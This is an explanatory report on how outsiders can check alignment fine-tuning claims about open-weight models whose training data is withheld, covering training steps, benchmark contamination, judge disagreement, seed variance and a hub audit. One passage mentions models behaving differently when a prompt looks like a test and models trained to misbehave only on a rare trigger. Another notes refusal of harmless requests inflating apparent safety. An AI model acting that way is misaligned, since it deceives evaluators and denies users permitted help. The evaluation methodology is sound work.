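# Checking alignment fine-tuning claims when the training data is not released

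## What does an alignment fine-tuning claim say, and what would it take to check it?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text using billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage but has no consistent way of answering questions or refusing requests. Further training on a smaller, selected set of material provides one. This further training is called alignment fine-tuning when its purpose is to change how the model behaves (what it refuses, how honest it is, whose instructions it follows). Anyone who has a model's weights can attempt it. Many people who do so publish the new model and claim that it is safer, more honest or less biased, often without releasing the data or code they used.

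Most of these models appear on a model hub, a public site where anyone can upload and download models. The main one is Hugging Face, a private company that also hosts code and datasets, as Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse noted in *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023). Uploaders there normally write a model card, a page that describes the model. A derivative is a model made by fine-tuning, adapting or merging existing models. According to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, 39 percent of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025 were based on Alibaba's Qwen family.

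On a model hub, "base model" often means only the model that another was derived from, and that original model may already have had alignment training. Qwen describes the Qwen3.5-27B weights as post-trained, so anyone who fine-tunes them is changing behavior that Qwen has already shaped.

Developers can release a model's weights without its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes open-weight models, such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, from fully open ones, whose developers release weights, data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, released with the data, code and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) of every training stage. In *Apertus 1.5*, the report on a Swiss public project, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard. They call for open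 weights, data, code, recipes and values, where "values" means the written charter that guides the model's alignment.

### The training steps and the data they consume

Developers usually align a model in up to three steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, so the data consists of prompts paired with the replies the developer wants. Xu and colleagues used 3,707,851 text examples, of which only 13,765 (about one in 270) come from the source labelled as safety data. An outsider could therefore obtain 99 percent of such a set and still lack the examples relevant to refusals.

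Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. For each pair it minimises

−log σ( β [ r(chosen) − r(rejected) ] )

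where r(answer) is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the model in training gives the answer, divided by the probability that a frozen reference copy, usually the starting model, gives it. The logistic function σ squeezes the result between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. Repeating a DPO run therefore takes the pairs, the frozen copy and β, and developers choose β very differently. Xu and colleagues set it to 25 in one DPO stage, with a length-normalised version of the method, and to 0.1 in another.

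They built their fixed preference set by having 24 models answer each prompt. A large Qwen model then graded the answers from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The best and worst answers to each prompt formed a pair, for a total of 245,898 pairs. Their other DPO stage, online DPO, has no fixed set. The model in training writes several answers to a prompt, a judge model scores them immediately, and the resulting pair exists only for that update. A developer can instead release the prompts, the judge and its grading instructions.

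Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards (often called "verifiable rewards", or RLVR) also has the model write its own answers, but a program grades them. The program compares a mathematical result with the known solution, runs code against test cases, or checks that a reply follows a required format. The data consists of prompts and checkers, and Apertus 1.5 used 349,300 prompts. Many developers run this step with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

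Alignment data covers example answers, preference pairs, prompts and the rules or judges that assign rewards. It is small compared with the text used for pretraining. OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, was pretrained on a 22.4-terabyte mix, then trained on 939,000 SFT examples, 378,000 preference samples and 29,900 reinforcement learning samples, according to Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. They also count targeted mathematics and reasoning data as alignment data.

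### Behaviour, cause and content

A behavioural claim concerns what the released model does, for instance that it refuses 95 percent of harmful requests. The evidence is a test that anyone with the weights and the same prompts, settings and scoring rule can rerun. A clearly different score refutes the claim, and a matching score confirms it for those prompts. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) consider open weights sufficient for evaluating a model and comparing it with others, because the person who runs it can hold the version fixed. They advise testers to record when and where they downloaded the model and to keep a copy if possible, because the uploader can update or withdraw it. If the model card omits the prompts or the scoring rule, outsiders can measure something similar but cannot recheck the reported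 number.

A causal claim is that a particular dataset or method produced the behaviour. Testing only the finished model can't settle this, since the same behaviour might come from the parent model or from another ingredient of the training. Checking the claim requires comparing training runs that differ in one respect. Xu and colleagues did this with their smaller model, starting both runs from the same SFT checkpoint. DPO on the fixed pairs barely changed its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following (80.2 before, 80.0 after), while online DPO raised it to 86.1. An outsider can run such a comparison only if the developer shares data and code. Michaelov and colleagues note that studying the role of training data often requires checkpoints and gradients too, and that repeating runs with different random seeds allows firmer conclusions.

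Fully open releases make this possible in practice. *WildTrace* (2026) reports new SFT, DPO and GRPO runs on the data published with Olmo 3. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies whether text about AI makes models misaligned. It followed Olmo 3's post-training recipe, with 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs, but left out the reinforcement learning.

Developers can get a causal claim wrong even with full access to their own training materials. Xu and colleagues dropped a last stage of charter training from their 70-billion-parameter model because it seemed to damage the model's mathematics. After the release, they traced the damage to the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into units, whose settings did not match between two runs. With the settings corrected, charter alignment rose by 2.4 percent and most other abilities did not change. The training data alone would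 not have exposed the mistake, because it was in the configuration.

A data-content claim is about what the training set contained or left out. A common example is that it contained no questions from the tests on which the developer reports scores. Finding one such question refutes the claim. Confirming it requires searching the whole set using a rule for what counts as a match, and the result depends heavily on that rule. Xu and colleagues searched their SFT data for word sequences shared with 595 benchmarks. In one multilingual dataset, the search flagged 9,114 samples, and a hand check of 100 suggested that about 71 percent were real translations of test questions. In their instruction-following data, most of the flagged samples only resembled a test in format.

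Not knowing what the training data contains can also undermine a claim about what caused an improvement. Ettinger and colleagues point out that researchers mostly try new reinforcement-learning methods on open-weight models whose pretraining data is undisclosed. If that data included the test questions, spurious rewards can raise scores as much as correct ones do, so the improvement is not evidence that the method works.

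### Reproducing and replicating

Reproducing a result means obtaining it again from the original authors' data and code, while replicating it means testing the same finding with a new implementation or new data. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction after reviewing 101 papers from a literature that uses the two words interchangeably. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), by the organisers of a 2019 programme at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, makes much the same distinction.

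Other authors use the two terms the other way round. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) quotes Drummond: "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them." The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) swapped its two definitions after the standards body NISO asked it to bring them into line with the rest of science, according to *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021). *Stability is Stable* (2023) dates the revised wording to 24 August 2020. A "replication" in a 2019 computing paper may therefore be the same kind of study as a "reproduction" in a 2021 paper.

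When the training data is hidden, reproduction is impossible by definition, and replication is less informative. If an outsider builds a new dataset from the description on a model card, trains on it and finds a weaker effect, the method may not work, or the new data may be worse than the hidden data. The outsider can't tell which from the result alone. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) adopts a scale from Gundersen and colleagues that grades research by what researchers share. A written description alone gets the lowest grade, R1. Adding code raises it to R2, and adding data raises it to R3. A model card released without code or data is R1, however detailed it is.

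### When data is usable

Outsiders need more than a dataset's name on a model card to reproduce fine-tuning. They need access to the complete dataset, permission to reuse it, and a fixed version of it, and it must be the data the developer used to train the released weights.

Readers can't reach the data if the model card names a dataset without linking it, which leaves them to guess among similar uploads, or if the link no longer works. The data is incomplete if the developer posts only a sample, because readers can't tell from it what the rest contains. Ettinger and colleagues offer samples, such as 150 billion tokens (word fragments) from a pretraining mix of about 6 trillion, but they also release the full mix, and the samples are for people with less computing power.

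Licences can block reuse of data even when it is complete and easy to find. Liesenfeld and colleagues cite Baize, a set of conversations that ChatGPT held with itself. Its creators released it "for research purposes only", so an academic could retrain on it, but a commercial auditor might not be allowed to.

A dataset's name may not identify the exact version used to train a model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists two SFT mixtures for the OLMo 2 family, one with the suffix "0225", and a separate preference mix for each of the four model sizes. Someone who downloaded "the OLMo 2 data" without those identifiers could easily train on the wrong set. If an uploader corrects or extends a dataset in place, the later version may include examples that were not used in training and lack some that were.

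Developers sometimes edit public datasets before training on them, so even the right version of a dataset may not match what the model learned from. Xu and colleagues found that the answers in a public safety dataset refused too many harmless prompts and occasionally complied with dangerous ones, so they had another model rewrite the answers. They also kept only the prompts from a public preference dataset. If the model card had listed only the names of these two datasets, readers would have looked at answers that Apertus never trained on. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by releasing the final data mixture and the preference pairs, with a list of dataset versions and licences.

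### Sorting the statements on one card

ReAligned-Qwen3.5 is a family of models that Eric Hartford, chief scientist of LazarusAI, made from Qwen3.5 to reduce Chinese state censorship, refusals and official framing in its answers. One model card describes the whole family. The statements below come from the copy on the page for the 2B version, Lazarus-Ai's *ReAligned-Qwen3.5-2B*, as of June 2026. A hosting company's page for the larger version, *ReAligned-Qwen3.5-27B* (2026), repeats the headline figures and describes the benchmark as internal.

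| Statement on the card | Kind | What would check it | What the card provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological bias falls from 84.2% to 4.1% | Behavioural | The benchmark prompts and the scorer, applied to both models | Scores overall and for three categories; no prompts, prompt count or named scorer |
| The parent's general capabilities survive | Behavioural | Standard tests before and after training | No capability scores |
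| Training only on prompts that the parent handled badly limits damage to capabilities | Causal | A second run without the filter | An outline of the filter |
| Training unblocks knowledge the parent already had | Causal | The SFT answers, and control runs | A statement of the aim |
| Every training prompt had drawn a biased or evasive answer from the parent | Data-content | The prompts and the parent's answers | No dataset named or linked |
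| The SFT answers are factual and direct | Data-content | The answers themselves | No dataset named or linked |

The 4.1 percent figure is the easiest of these to test approximately and the hardest to interpret. The card identifies the reward model for the GRPO step, a small classifier. If the same classifier also scored the benchmark, the low figure partly measures how well training optimised for that classifier, and Hartford recommends human evaluation to check for that kind of over-optimisation. It is also unclear whether the benchmark prompts went through the filter that removed questions the parent already answered acceptably. If they did, the selection would have raised the parent's 84.2 percent. Identifying the parent also requires some care, since the table calls it "Qwen3.5 Base" while Qwen presents the 27B weights as post-trained.

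The classifier's labels raise a different doubt, which is whether training overcorrected the model. The model card describes the rewarded answers as "internationally contextualized". Hartford's card for the classifier, *ReAligned Classifier*, calls the same class "Western-biased" and puts neutral framing near a probability of 0.5. If the reward keeps rising with the probability of that class, it would push the model past neutral. The model card lists overcorrection towards Western institutional framing as a possible limitation, but the bias table has no column for it. The 1,519,759 labelled examples might show where the line between the classes fell, but the classifier's card doesn't name a dataset either.

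The SFT answers may have taught the model the facts, which is an obvious alternative to the statement that its knowledge was unblocked. Reading those answers and training a control model without them would help considerably in deciding between the two explanations. Hartford writes that the release is meant to support "reproducible research". The card supports replication, in the sense used here, because another developer could write new prompts and answers, use the public classifier and see whether a similar change appears.

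Alignment claims can also carry over to derived models. *ReAligned Qwen3.5 35B A3B NVFP4*, FriendliAI's page for a copy compressed from 70.2 to 21.7 gigabytes, refers readers to the parent model's card for the evaluation and says it applies "unchanged". *Warrior-Qwen3.5-4B*, a further fine-tune of the 4B version, names its own SFT dataset on Hugging Face. An outsider could use that dataset to try to reproduce the Warrior fine-tuning, but not the earlier realignment.

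## What can be checked when only the weights are released?

Outsiders who have only a model's weights can test most claims about its behaviour. They can rarely settle claims about what caused that behaviour or what the training data contained, because many different training sets could produce the same refusals. Researchers can sometimes recover pieces of training text from a model, but these can't show what the full dataset left out. Even refusal rates need careful interpretation, since they depend on the prompts, the judge, the system prompt and the comparison model.

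### Memorised test prompts

Suppose a developer reports that fine-tuning raised a model's refusal rate on 320 harmful prompts from 60 to 90 percent, or from 192 refusals to 288. The model may have become more cautious, or it may have memorised test prompts that appeared in the training data paired with refusals. If it always refuses memorised prompts and treats the others as before, memorising 75 percent of the test prompts would explain the whole gain. The model would refuse all 240 memorised prompts and 60 percent of the other 80, which is 48, for a total of 288.

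A tester can separate these explanations by writing fresh prompts of the same kind and difficulty. The developer's 90 percent is compatible with very different results on them:

| Share of the original prompts memorised | Refusals on the original 320 | Refusal rate on fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 240 + 48 = 288 | 60% |
| 50% | 160 + 128 = 288 | 80% |
| None | 288 | 90% |

Under these assumptions, the memorised share equals (original rate − fresh rate) / (1 − fresh rate). With 320 fresh prompts, the sampling error is about five percentage points either way, so the test can easily distinguish 60 percent from 90 percent.

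Accidental overlap between training data and a test can be much smaller than 75 percent. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a project that trains models to refuse in a psychologically informed way, found 37 of the 440 base prompts of SORRY-Bench, a common refusal test, in its own training data. Both the test and the training data had drawn on public safety datasets. The researchers removed the 37 prompts, 8.4 percent of the total, before testing. Keeping them would have added about 3.4 points to the score of a model that refused 60 percent of the other prompts, so overlap on that scale could not produce a 30-point gain. The researchers could count the overlap only because they had the training data, so an outsider with just the weights would not know whether it was 8 percent or 75 percent.

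Training directly on test questions has a larger effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared two fine-tunes of the same Qwen model, one trained on 15,000 clean examples and the other on a slightly smaller set that included three copies of six benchmarks. The contaminated model scored 10.8 points higher on average, and on two of the benchmarks it beat a model trained on 1.2 million clean examples. These benchmarks tested mathematics and science, so the size of the effect may not carry over to refusals. A model can use one stock refusal for every harmful prompt, which makes refusals easy to memorise but may also help the model refuse prompts it has never seen.

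In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models, which are classifiers that flag harmful requests before a chat model answers them. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0 percent of prompts from public datasets correctly but only 33.8 percent of newly written ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests that contaminated training data may explain the drops. However, only 145 prompts were new, and many presented a harmful request as corporate or academic work, which makes the request harder to recognise even for a model that has never seen the public datasets.

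Testing the parent model on both sets would help. If the parent also does worse on the new prompts, they are probably harder. The developer's claim depends on whether the fine-tuned model keeps its lead over the parent on the new prompts.

Developers sometimes report their own checks for overlap between training data and benchmarks. According to *HARC* (2026), a paper on a safety-training method, one training dataset overlaps with the attack benchmarks "in topic but not in exact prompt". An exact-match search misses paraphrases, but because the paper names its training datasets, readers can search them again with a looser matching rule. They can't do this when a developer doesn't name its datasets.

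If the refusal rate on fresh prompts is also 90 percent, the behavioural claim holds for prompts of that kind, but the result doesn't show which data caused the gain. The gain may also be narrow. The fine-tuned *PsychoSafe* model behaved well on prompts like those in its training data but refused only 17.0 percent of the unsafe requests in a separate test, compared with 59.0 percent for its base model. A tester who writes fresh prompts only in the developer's style would miss a failure like that.

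### Judges and system prompts

Testers usually have another language model judge whether each answer is a refusal or is harmful, rather than read thousands of answers themselves. The choice of judge can change the result considerably. *MUSE* (2026) reports that GPT-4o labelled 12.1 percent of 190 replies as complying with a harmful request, while GPT-5.2 labelled 4.7 percent of the same replies that way.

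Larger panels of judges disagree too. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) ran seven safety judges on the same set of responses and found a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. One pair of judges agreed fairly well (0.668 on a similar scale), while another barely agreed more than chance would predict (0.033). *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges are poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. An overall rate from a single judge in a model card may therefore be more reliable for some kinds of harm than for others.

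Disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,442 human-verified labels and found that, on adversarial prompts, they did only slightly better on average than a coin toss. The judges also overestimated how often attacks succeeded. This makes it harder to check for contamination with fresh prompts, because the obvious way to write them is to disguise harmful requests in new ways, and judges are unreliable on disguised requests.

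Using the same judge for both models removes part of the problem. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) varied the model under test, the model that wrote the probing questions and the judge. The model under test had the largest effect on the score (a partial η² of 0.52, where higher means a larger effect), but the question writer (0.28) and the judge (0.25) also mattered. They argue that much of the disagreement between judges cancels out when one judge scores both models. The disagreement doesn't cancel if the judge misses the failures that matter most, and their smallest judge rated 44 percent of severe failures as minor or as passes. Repeated testing also matters, because a single run on ordinary safety-trained models was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run average on a 100-point scale.

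The system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message, can have an even larger effect. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested whether models avoid unsafe tool calls (actions such as running a command). Changing only the system prompt moved GPT-5.2's safe rate between 16 and 73 percent, and Claude's between 74 and 95 percent. A developer could honestly report a 30-point improvement that came partly from a stricter system prompt in the second test. An outsider can rule this out by giving both models the same system prompt, and should then repeat the comparison with at least one other prompt, since users will write their own.

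Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that open models can often tell test prompts from ordinary use, although their accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers controlled for format. Test-like framing changed the models' safety behaviour, but the effect depended on the type of cue and on the judge. The paper recommends testing each request in two versions, one that looks like an evaluation and one that looks like real use. Neither version would reliably expose a model trained to misbehave only in response to a rare phrase or other unusual input.

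### Differences between training runs

Two models can differ in safety even when the developer trains them on the same data with the same settings. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on harmless instruction data and repeated each run with five random seeds. The seed controls chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, a Llama-3.2-1B model fulfilled 73 percent of the 440 harmful SORRY-Bench requests with one seed and 82 percent with another.

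This weakens the claim that the method produced the result, but not a claim about one particular set of released weights, because anyone can test those weights. A developer might train five models and publish only the safest, and nobody could tell from its weights that the other four existed. Researchers also repeat runs of their own methods more often than runs of competing methods. The *HARC* team trained its own method with three seeds but reported the competing methods with one seed each. The hypothetical 30-point gain is well beyond the nine-point range that Fraser and colleagues saw, but a gain of three or four points falls within it.

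### An audit of public fine-tunes

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested fine-tuned models from a public hub to find out how much safety they had lost and whether a small change to the weights could restore it. They used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts in total, grouped into safety, cyber misuse, over-refusal of harmless requests, and general ability. The safety score is an average over five benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 100, and a majority vote of three judge models decides each label.

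Eight models in the Llama-3.2-1B family averaged 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's official instruct model, which Meta had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B averaged 0.7 points higher than their official model. The pattern reversed in larger models, where four Llama-3.1-8B derivatives averaged 1.4 points higher than their official model and four Qwen3.5-27B derivatives averaged 2.3 points lower than theirs.

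The Qwen average is small, but individual models varied widely. Sushi-Coder, a coding model, scored 13.5 points below the official model on safety, while Qwen3-1.7B-FC, a tool-use model, scored 18.5 points above it. But the tool-use model also did 29.7 points worse on the over-refusal tests, so at least part of its apparent safety came from refusing harmless requests. Refusal counts can also mislead in comparisons between developers. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested four large Chinese models and found unsafe-answer rates from 11.06 to 28.43 percent, but the models' refusal rates did not explain their order.

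The 27B group includes ReAligned-Qwen3.5-27B, whose model card reports reduced political bias but gives no capability scores. Han and Takahashi found that its average over four groups of tests was 0.3 points higher than its parent's. This gives some outside support to the card's statement that general capabilities survived, although the average could rise even if scores in one group fell. The comparison doesn't test the claim about bias.

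The audit's averages don't estimate how safe fine-tuned models are in general, because Han and Takahashi chose the models by hand from those with better-documented model cards. They set aside about 60 percent of the prompts to build their patch, which leaves only roughly 5,000 for the headline scores. They also gave every model the same system prompt, with an instruction to refuse unsafe requests. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it may restore refusals that a model would not give in ordinary use.

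The judges are a bigger concern. On 275,966 answers from patched models, all three gave the same label only 22.4 percent of the time. Most of the labels have two options, and three judges picking between two options at random would agree 25 percent of the time. By majority vote, the patch improved the safety of the small Llama models by 8.5 points, but two of the three judges, used alone, showed a loss of 0.1. Han and Takahashi therefore treat their point differences as indications of direction. Agreement varied by test. A separate AI judge matched the majority on 79.2 percent of a sample from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but on only 52.5 percent of a sample about cyberattacks.

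One result makes me-too confidence in the safety scores difficult.

The Llama group includes an "abliterated" model, which its maker modified to remove its tendency to refuse. It scored only 1.9 points below the official model on safety. Gautam and colleagues validated their own safety test by checking whether it could separate an ordinary model from its abliterated version, which it did almost perfectly in most configurations. The small gap in the audit could mean that the removal was ineffective, that the system prompt restored the refusals, or that the judges missed the difference.

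### Which model to compare with

The Llama group also includes Llama-3.2-1B-Aegis-SFT-DPO, which was trained on an Nvidia content-safety dataset and scored 14.2 points lower on safety than the official instruct model. At first glance, the safety training appears to have made the model much less safe.

The model's starting point suggests a different reading. In *Llama-3.2-1B-Aegis-SFT-DPO*, the uploader, ahczhg, gives the parent as meta-llama/Llama-3.2-1B, the raw base model without Meta's instruction and safety training. ahczhg's training instructions, *llama 3.2 safe finetuning*, name the same checkpoint. The raw base scored 17.5 points below the instruct model in the audit, so Aegis was 3.3 points safer than the model it came from.

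| Aegis compared with | Safety | Cyber misuse | Avoiding over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official instruct model | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Raw base, its actual parent | +3.3 | +4.6 | −4.3 | +1.0 |

The weights support the uploader's account. Han and Takahashi found that one weight matrix differed from the instruct model's by 18.3 percent in both Aegis and the raw base. This match is expected because the uploader's settings changed only the attention layers, which don't include that matrix. Anyone who downloads the models can repeat the comparison, so outsiders can sometimes verify which model another was trained from without any training data.

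The official instruct model scored much better, which matters to someone choosing a model to deploy. To judge what the Aegis training did, the right comparison is with the raw base, and there the evidence for an improvement is weak. The training used only 500 examples, and a 3.3-point difference is smaller than the variation that Fraser and colleagues found between seeds. The model card describes safety awareness as "Enhanced" relative to the base but gives no scores.

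The same issue affects the audit's average. Han and Takahashi count the raw base itself as one of the eight Llama derivatives. Without it, the mean safety loss falls from 4.9 points to 3.1. Aegis never had the instruct model's safety training to lose, and leaving it out too reduces the mean loss to about 1.3 points. A third model, code-instruct, shows the same 18.3 percent difference in weights and may also have started from the raw base.

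Model names make it easy to confuse a base model with its instruction-tuned version. Fraser and colleagues describe their Llama model as instruction-tuned, but their link leads to meta-llama/Llama-3.2-1B, which Han and Takahashi list as the version before instruction training. A claim that fine-tuning "improved safety by 20 points" is hard to interpret unless the developer identifies the exact parent checkpoint.

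### Unreported help from a teacher model

Even with the right parent model, a tester may credit the wrong part of the training. Developers often train on answers written by a stronger model, called a teacher. If the teacher refuses harmful requests, the new model can learn to refuse them by imitation. A developer who reports only a new training algorithm may then credit it with an improvement that came from the teacher's answers.

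Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in two instruction datasets and replaced the original answers with ones that the Llama model had written itself. The model was much less harmful after fine-tuning on its own answers than after fine-tuning on the originals, although neither version was meant to teach safety. Someone who knew only the questions could not have identified the source of the answers as the cause.

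The name of a public dataset occasionally suggests which model was the teacher, meaning the model that wrote the training answers. Han and Takahashi list a training set for Sushi-Coder called "claude-4.5-opus-hr-250x", which suggests answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. When the developer names no dataset, a tester can notice that a model's refusals sound like Claude's, but similar wording could also come from the parent model or from public data containing Claude's answers. To tell these explanations apart, the tester would need the training answers and a second training run with the suspected teacher's answers replaced.

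## How often do fine-tuned models on public hubs come with their data and code?

Few models on Hugging Face come with training data that an outsider can identify, let alone download. Estimates of the share with a named dataset range from about 10 percent of repositories to about 40 percent of downloads, and much of the difference comes from what researchers counted. In the most relevant count for fine-tuned models, from January 2026, 13 percent of the derivatives of four small models and 24 percent of the derivatives of a larger one had a documented dataset. No published count appears to show how many safety fine-tunes come with the data an outsider would need to reproduce the training.

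### Repositories that name a dataset

Each model on the hub has a repository, a folder that holds the weights and the model card. At the top of the card, the uploader can fill in metadata, which are machine-readable fields such as the licence, the parent model and the training datasets. Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain*, collected the metadata of 760,460 models in July 2024. Only 75,516 of them (9.9 percent) had at least one training dataset listed, and 15.4 percent had a parent model listed.

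The true share is higher than 9.9 percent, because some uploaders name their data only in the text of the card or in a linked paper. Stalnaker and colleagues measured the same kind of gap for licences. They read the cards of the 100 most-downloaded models with no licence in the metadata and found licensing information elsewhere for 16 of them.

The hub also holds many exercises and abandoned tests, which pull the figure down. The 2024 collection includes 5,660 models called "ppo-LunarLander-v2", most of them probably practice runs, and 3,900 called "test". *Model Card Metadata Collection from Hugging Face to Foster Multidisciplinary AI Research*, by Suryani, Karmakar and colleagues, reports that almost half of the models in metadata gathered up to March 2025 had no recorded downloads.

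Schölzel (2024), in *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub*, avoided much of this clutter by keeping only repositories with at least three likes. About 30 percent of those listed training data in their metadata at the end of September 2023, down from 40 percent in 2021 and 2022. Schölzel's preliminary look at card histories suggested that uploaders rarely change a finished card, so the decline probably comes from newer models with thinner metadata rather than from deletions.

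An earlier study, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), looked at the text of the cards. It covered 74,970 repositories as of October 2022, of which 32,111 had a card. About 74 percent of the cards had a section on training, and 33 percent of those sections described the training data, so about one card in four, or 10 percent of all repositories, included such a description. The result is close to the 2024 metadata figure, but the two measure slightly different things. The study used a topic model to find sentences about the data, such as its size or how the developer cleaned it, and a card can contain those without naming a dataset.

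Even a dataset named in a model's metadata may be impossible to find. Stalnaker and colleagues could not match 34,159 dataset references, covering 4,755 different names, to any public dataset on Hugging Face. Some of those datasets are probably hosted on other sites, while others may be private, deleted or listed under a misspelled name. In another 1,416 cases, the uploader had entered the name of a model in the dataset field. An outsider can't tell whether that was a mistake or meant that the uploader trained on that model's answers.

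On the hub, 27.6 percent of datasets had a machine-readable licence. An outsider who finds the right dataset may still have to search for its terms of reuse or guess them.

The datasets that uploaders declare are rarely alignment data. Two of the hub's ten most-liked datasets in 2024, Anthropic's hh-rlhf and OpenAssistant's oasst1, contained human feedback for training chat models. Neither was among the ten that uploaders declared most often, which were mostly older datasets for tasks such as classifying text, recognising images and transcribing speech. Uploaders declared the tenth 880 times, so at most 880 of the 760,460 models declared hh-rlhf, and at most 880 declared oasst1.

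### Downloads of models with public data

The most-cited decline in openness is reported in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 Hugging Face models between June 2020 and August 2025. Metadata was too patchy to show what data these models had used, so trained annotators examined the 200 most-downloaded models of every week by hand. This sample of 2,875 models accounted for 49.6 percent of all downloads.

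The annotators read the model cards and, where necessary, papers and code repositories. They counted a model's data as available only if the developer had named the datasets and all the main ones were public. The share of downloads that met this standard fell by half:

| Period of download | Data named and public | No information on data | Quantised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 2022 | 79.3% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
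| 2023 | 58.5% | 23.4% | 1.1% |
| 2024 | 53.5% | 31.6% | 3.8% |
| 2025, to August | 39.8% | 43.1% | 12.2% |

The two data columns leave out downloads of models whose developers described their data only in general terms or named data that isn't public. The last column gives the share of downloads that went to quantised models, which are compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the repository counts, because they weight each model by its downloads. Suppose a hub holds 100 models and receives 1,000 downloads, 900 of them for the only model with public data. Public data then accompanies 1 percent of the repositories but 90 percent of the downloads. The real hub shows a similar imbalance. In Liang and colleagues' sample, fewer than half of the repositories had a card, but those that did received 90.5 percent of the downloads. Download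 figures are useful for judging what people are running, but the repository figures are probably a better guide for someone who wants to check a little-known safety fine-tune.

The fall from 79.3 to 39.8 percent also doesn't show that individual developers became more secretive, because the mix of downloaded models changed. Before late 2022, about three quarters of downloads went to text encoders, small models such as BERT that turn text into numbers for search or classification. BERT's training data is public. By 2025, encoders had dropped to a third of downloads. If the newer kinds of model were less open from the start, this shift would have lowered the average even without any developer changing their habits.

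The figures also depend on how annotators treated derivatives, which they judged only on the data the maker had added. A fine-tune of BERT counts as "not disclosed" if its maker mentions no additional data, however open BERT itself is. This is the right rule for checking a fine-tuning claim, since the parent model's data can't show what the fine-tuning did. But the annotators' definition of a derivative includes quantised copies, whose makers may not have trained them on anything and so may have no data to disclose.

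Between 2024 and 2025, the share of downloads with no information on data rose by 11.5 percentage points, while the share going to quantised models rose by 8.4. If the annotators marked nearly all quantised copies as "not disclosed", quantisation could account for most of the 11.5-point rise. It can't explain why the share with no information on data jumped from 9.8 to 23.4 percent in 2023, when quantised models received only 1.1 percent of downloads.

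Aligned models account for a small share of downloads. In 2025, models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback received 4.1 percent of downloads and models with instruction fine-tuning received 6.5 percent, compared with 23 percent for image generators. Longpre and colleagues don't give the share with public data for each training method, so aligned models could have public data far more or less often than average without changing the overall figure much.

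### Safety information on popular model cards

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6 percent) had a model card, 425 (85 percent) had a licence and 376 (75.2 percent) had safety-specific fields. Only 106 had an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may not do with the model.

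The 75.2 percent figure is little help in judging whether anyone could check a safety claim. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for terms from a risk framework published by NIST, the US standards agency, and found terms on information security in 288 cards and on harmful bias in 183. A card can match these terms by warning that the model "may generate harmful content", and Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections contain only such disclaimers. They also found that developers rarely disclose in any standard form whether another model supplied the training answers or preference judgments. A tester would need this information to separate the effect of a new training method from the influence of a teacher model.

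The 2026 result is not reliable evidence of rapid progress since 2023, because the older figure was measured differently. Schölzel found that 15 to 20 percent of cards had a heading on risk, bias, limitations, safety or ethics in 2023. That sample covered every repository with three likes, and a card with a safety term only in its body did not count.

Among the 500, popularity was almost unrelated to the amount of safety documentation. Download numbers explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how many governance terms a card contained, while the developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many such terms, and cards from Qwen few. Many fine-tuners start from a Qwen model, so the base model's card may include little about the safety training they are about to change.

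### Fine-tunes that document their data and safety measures

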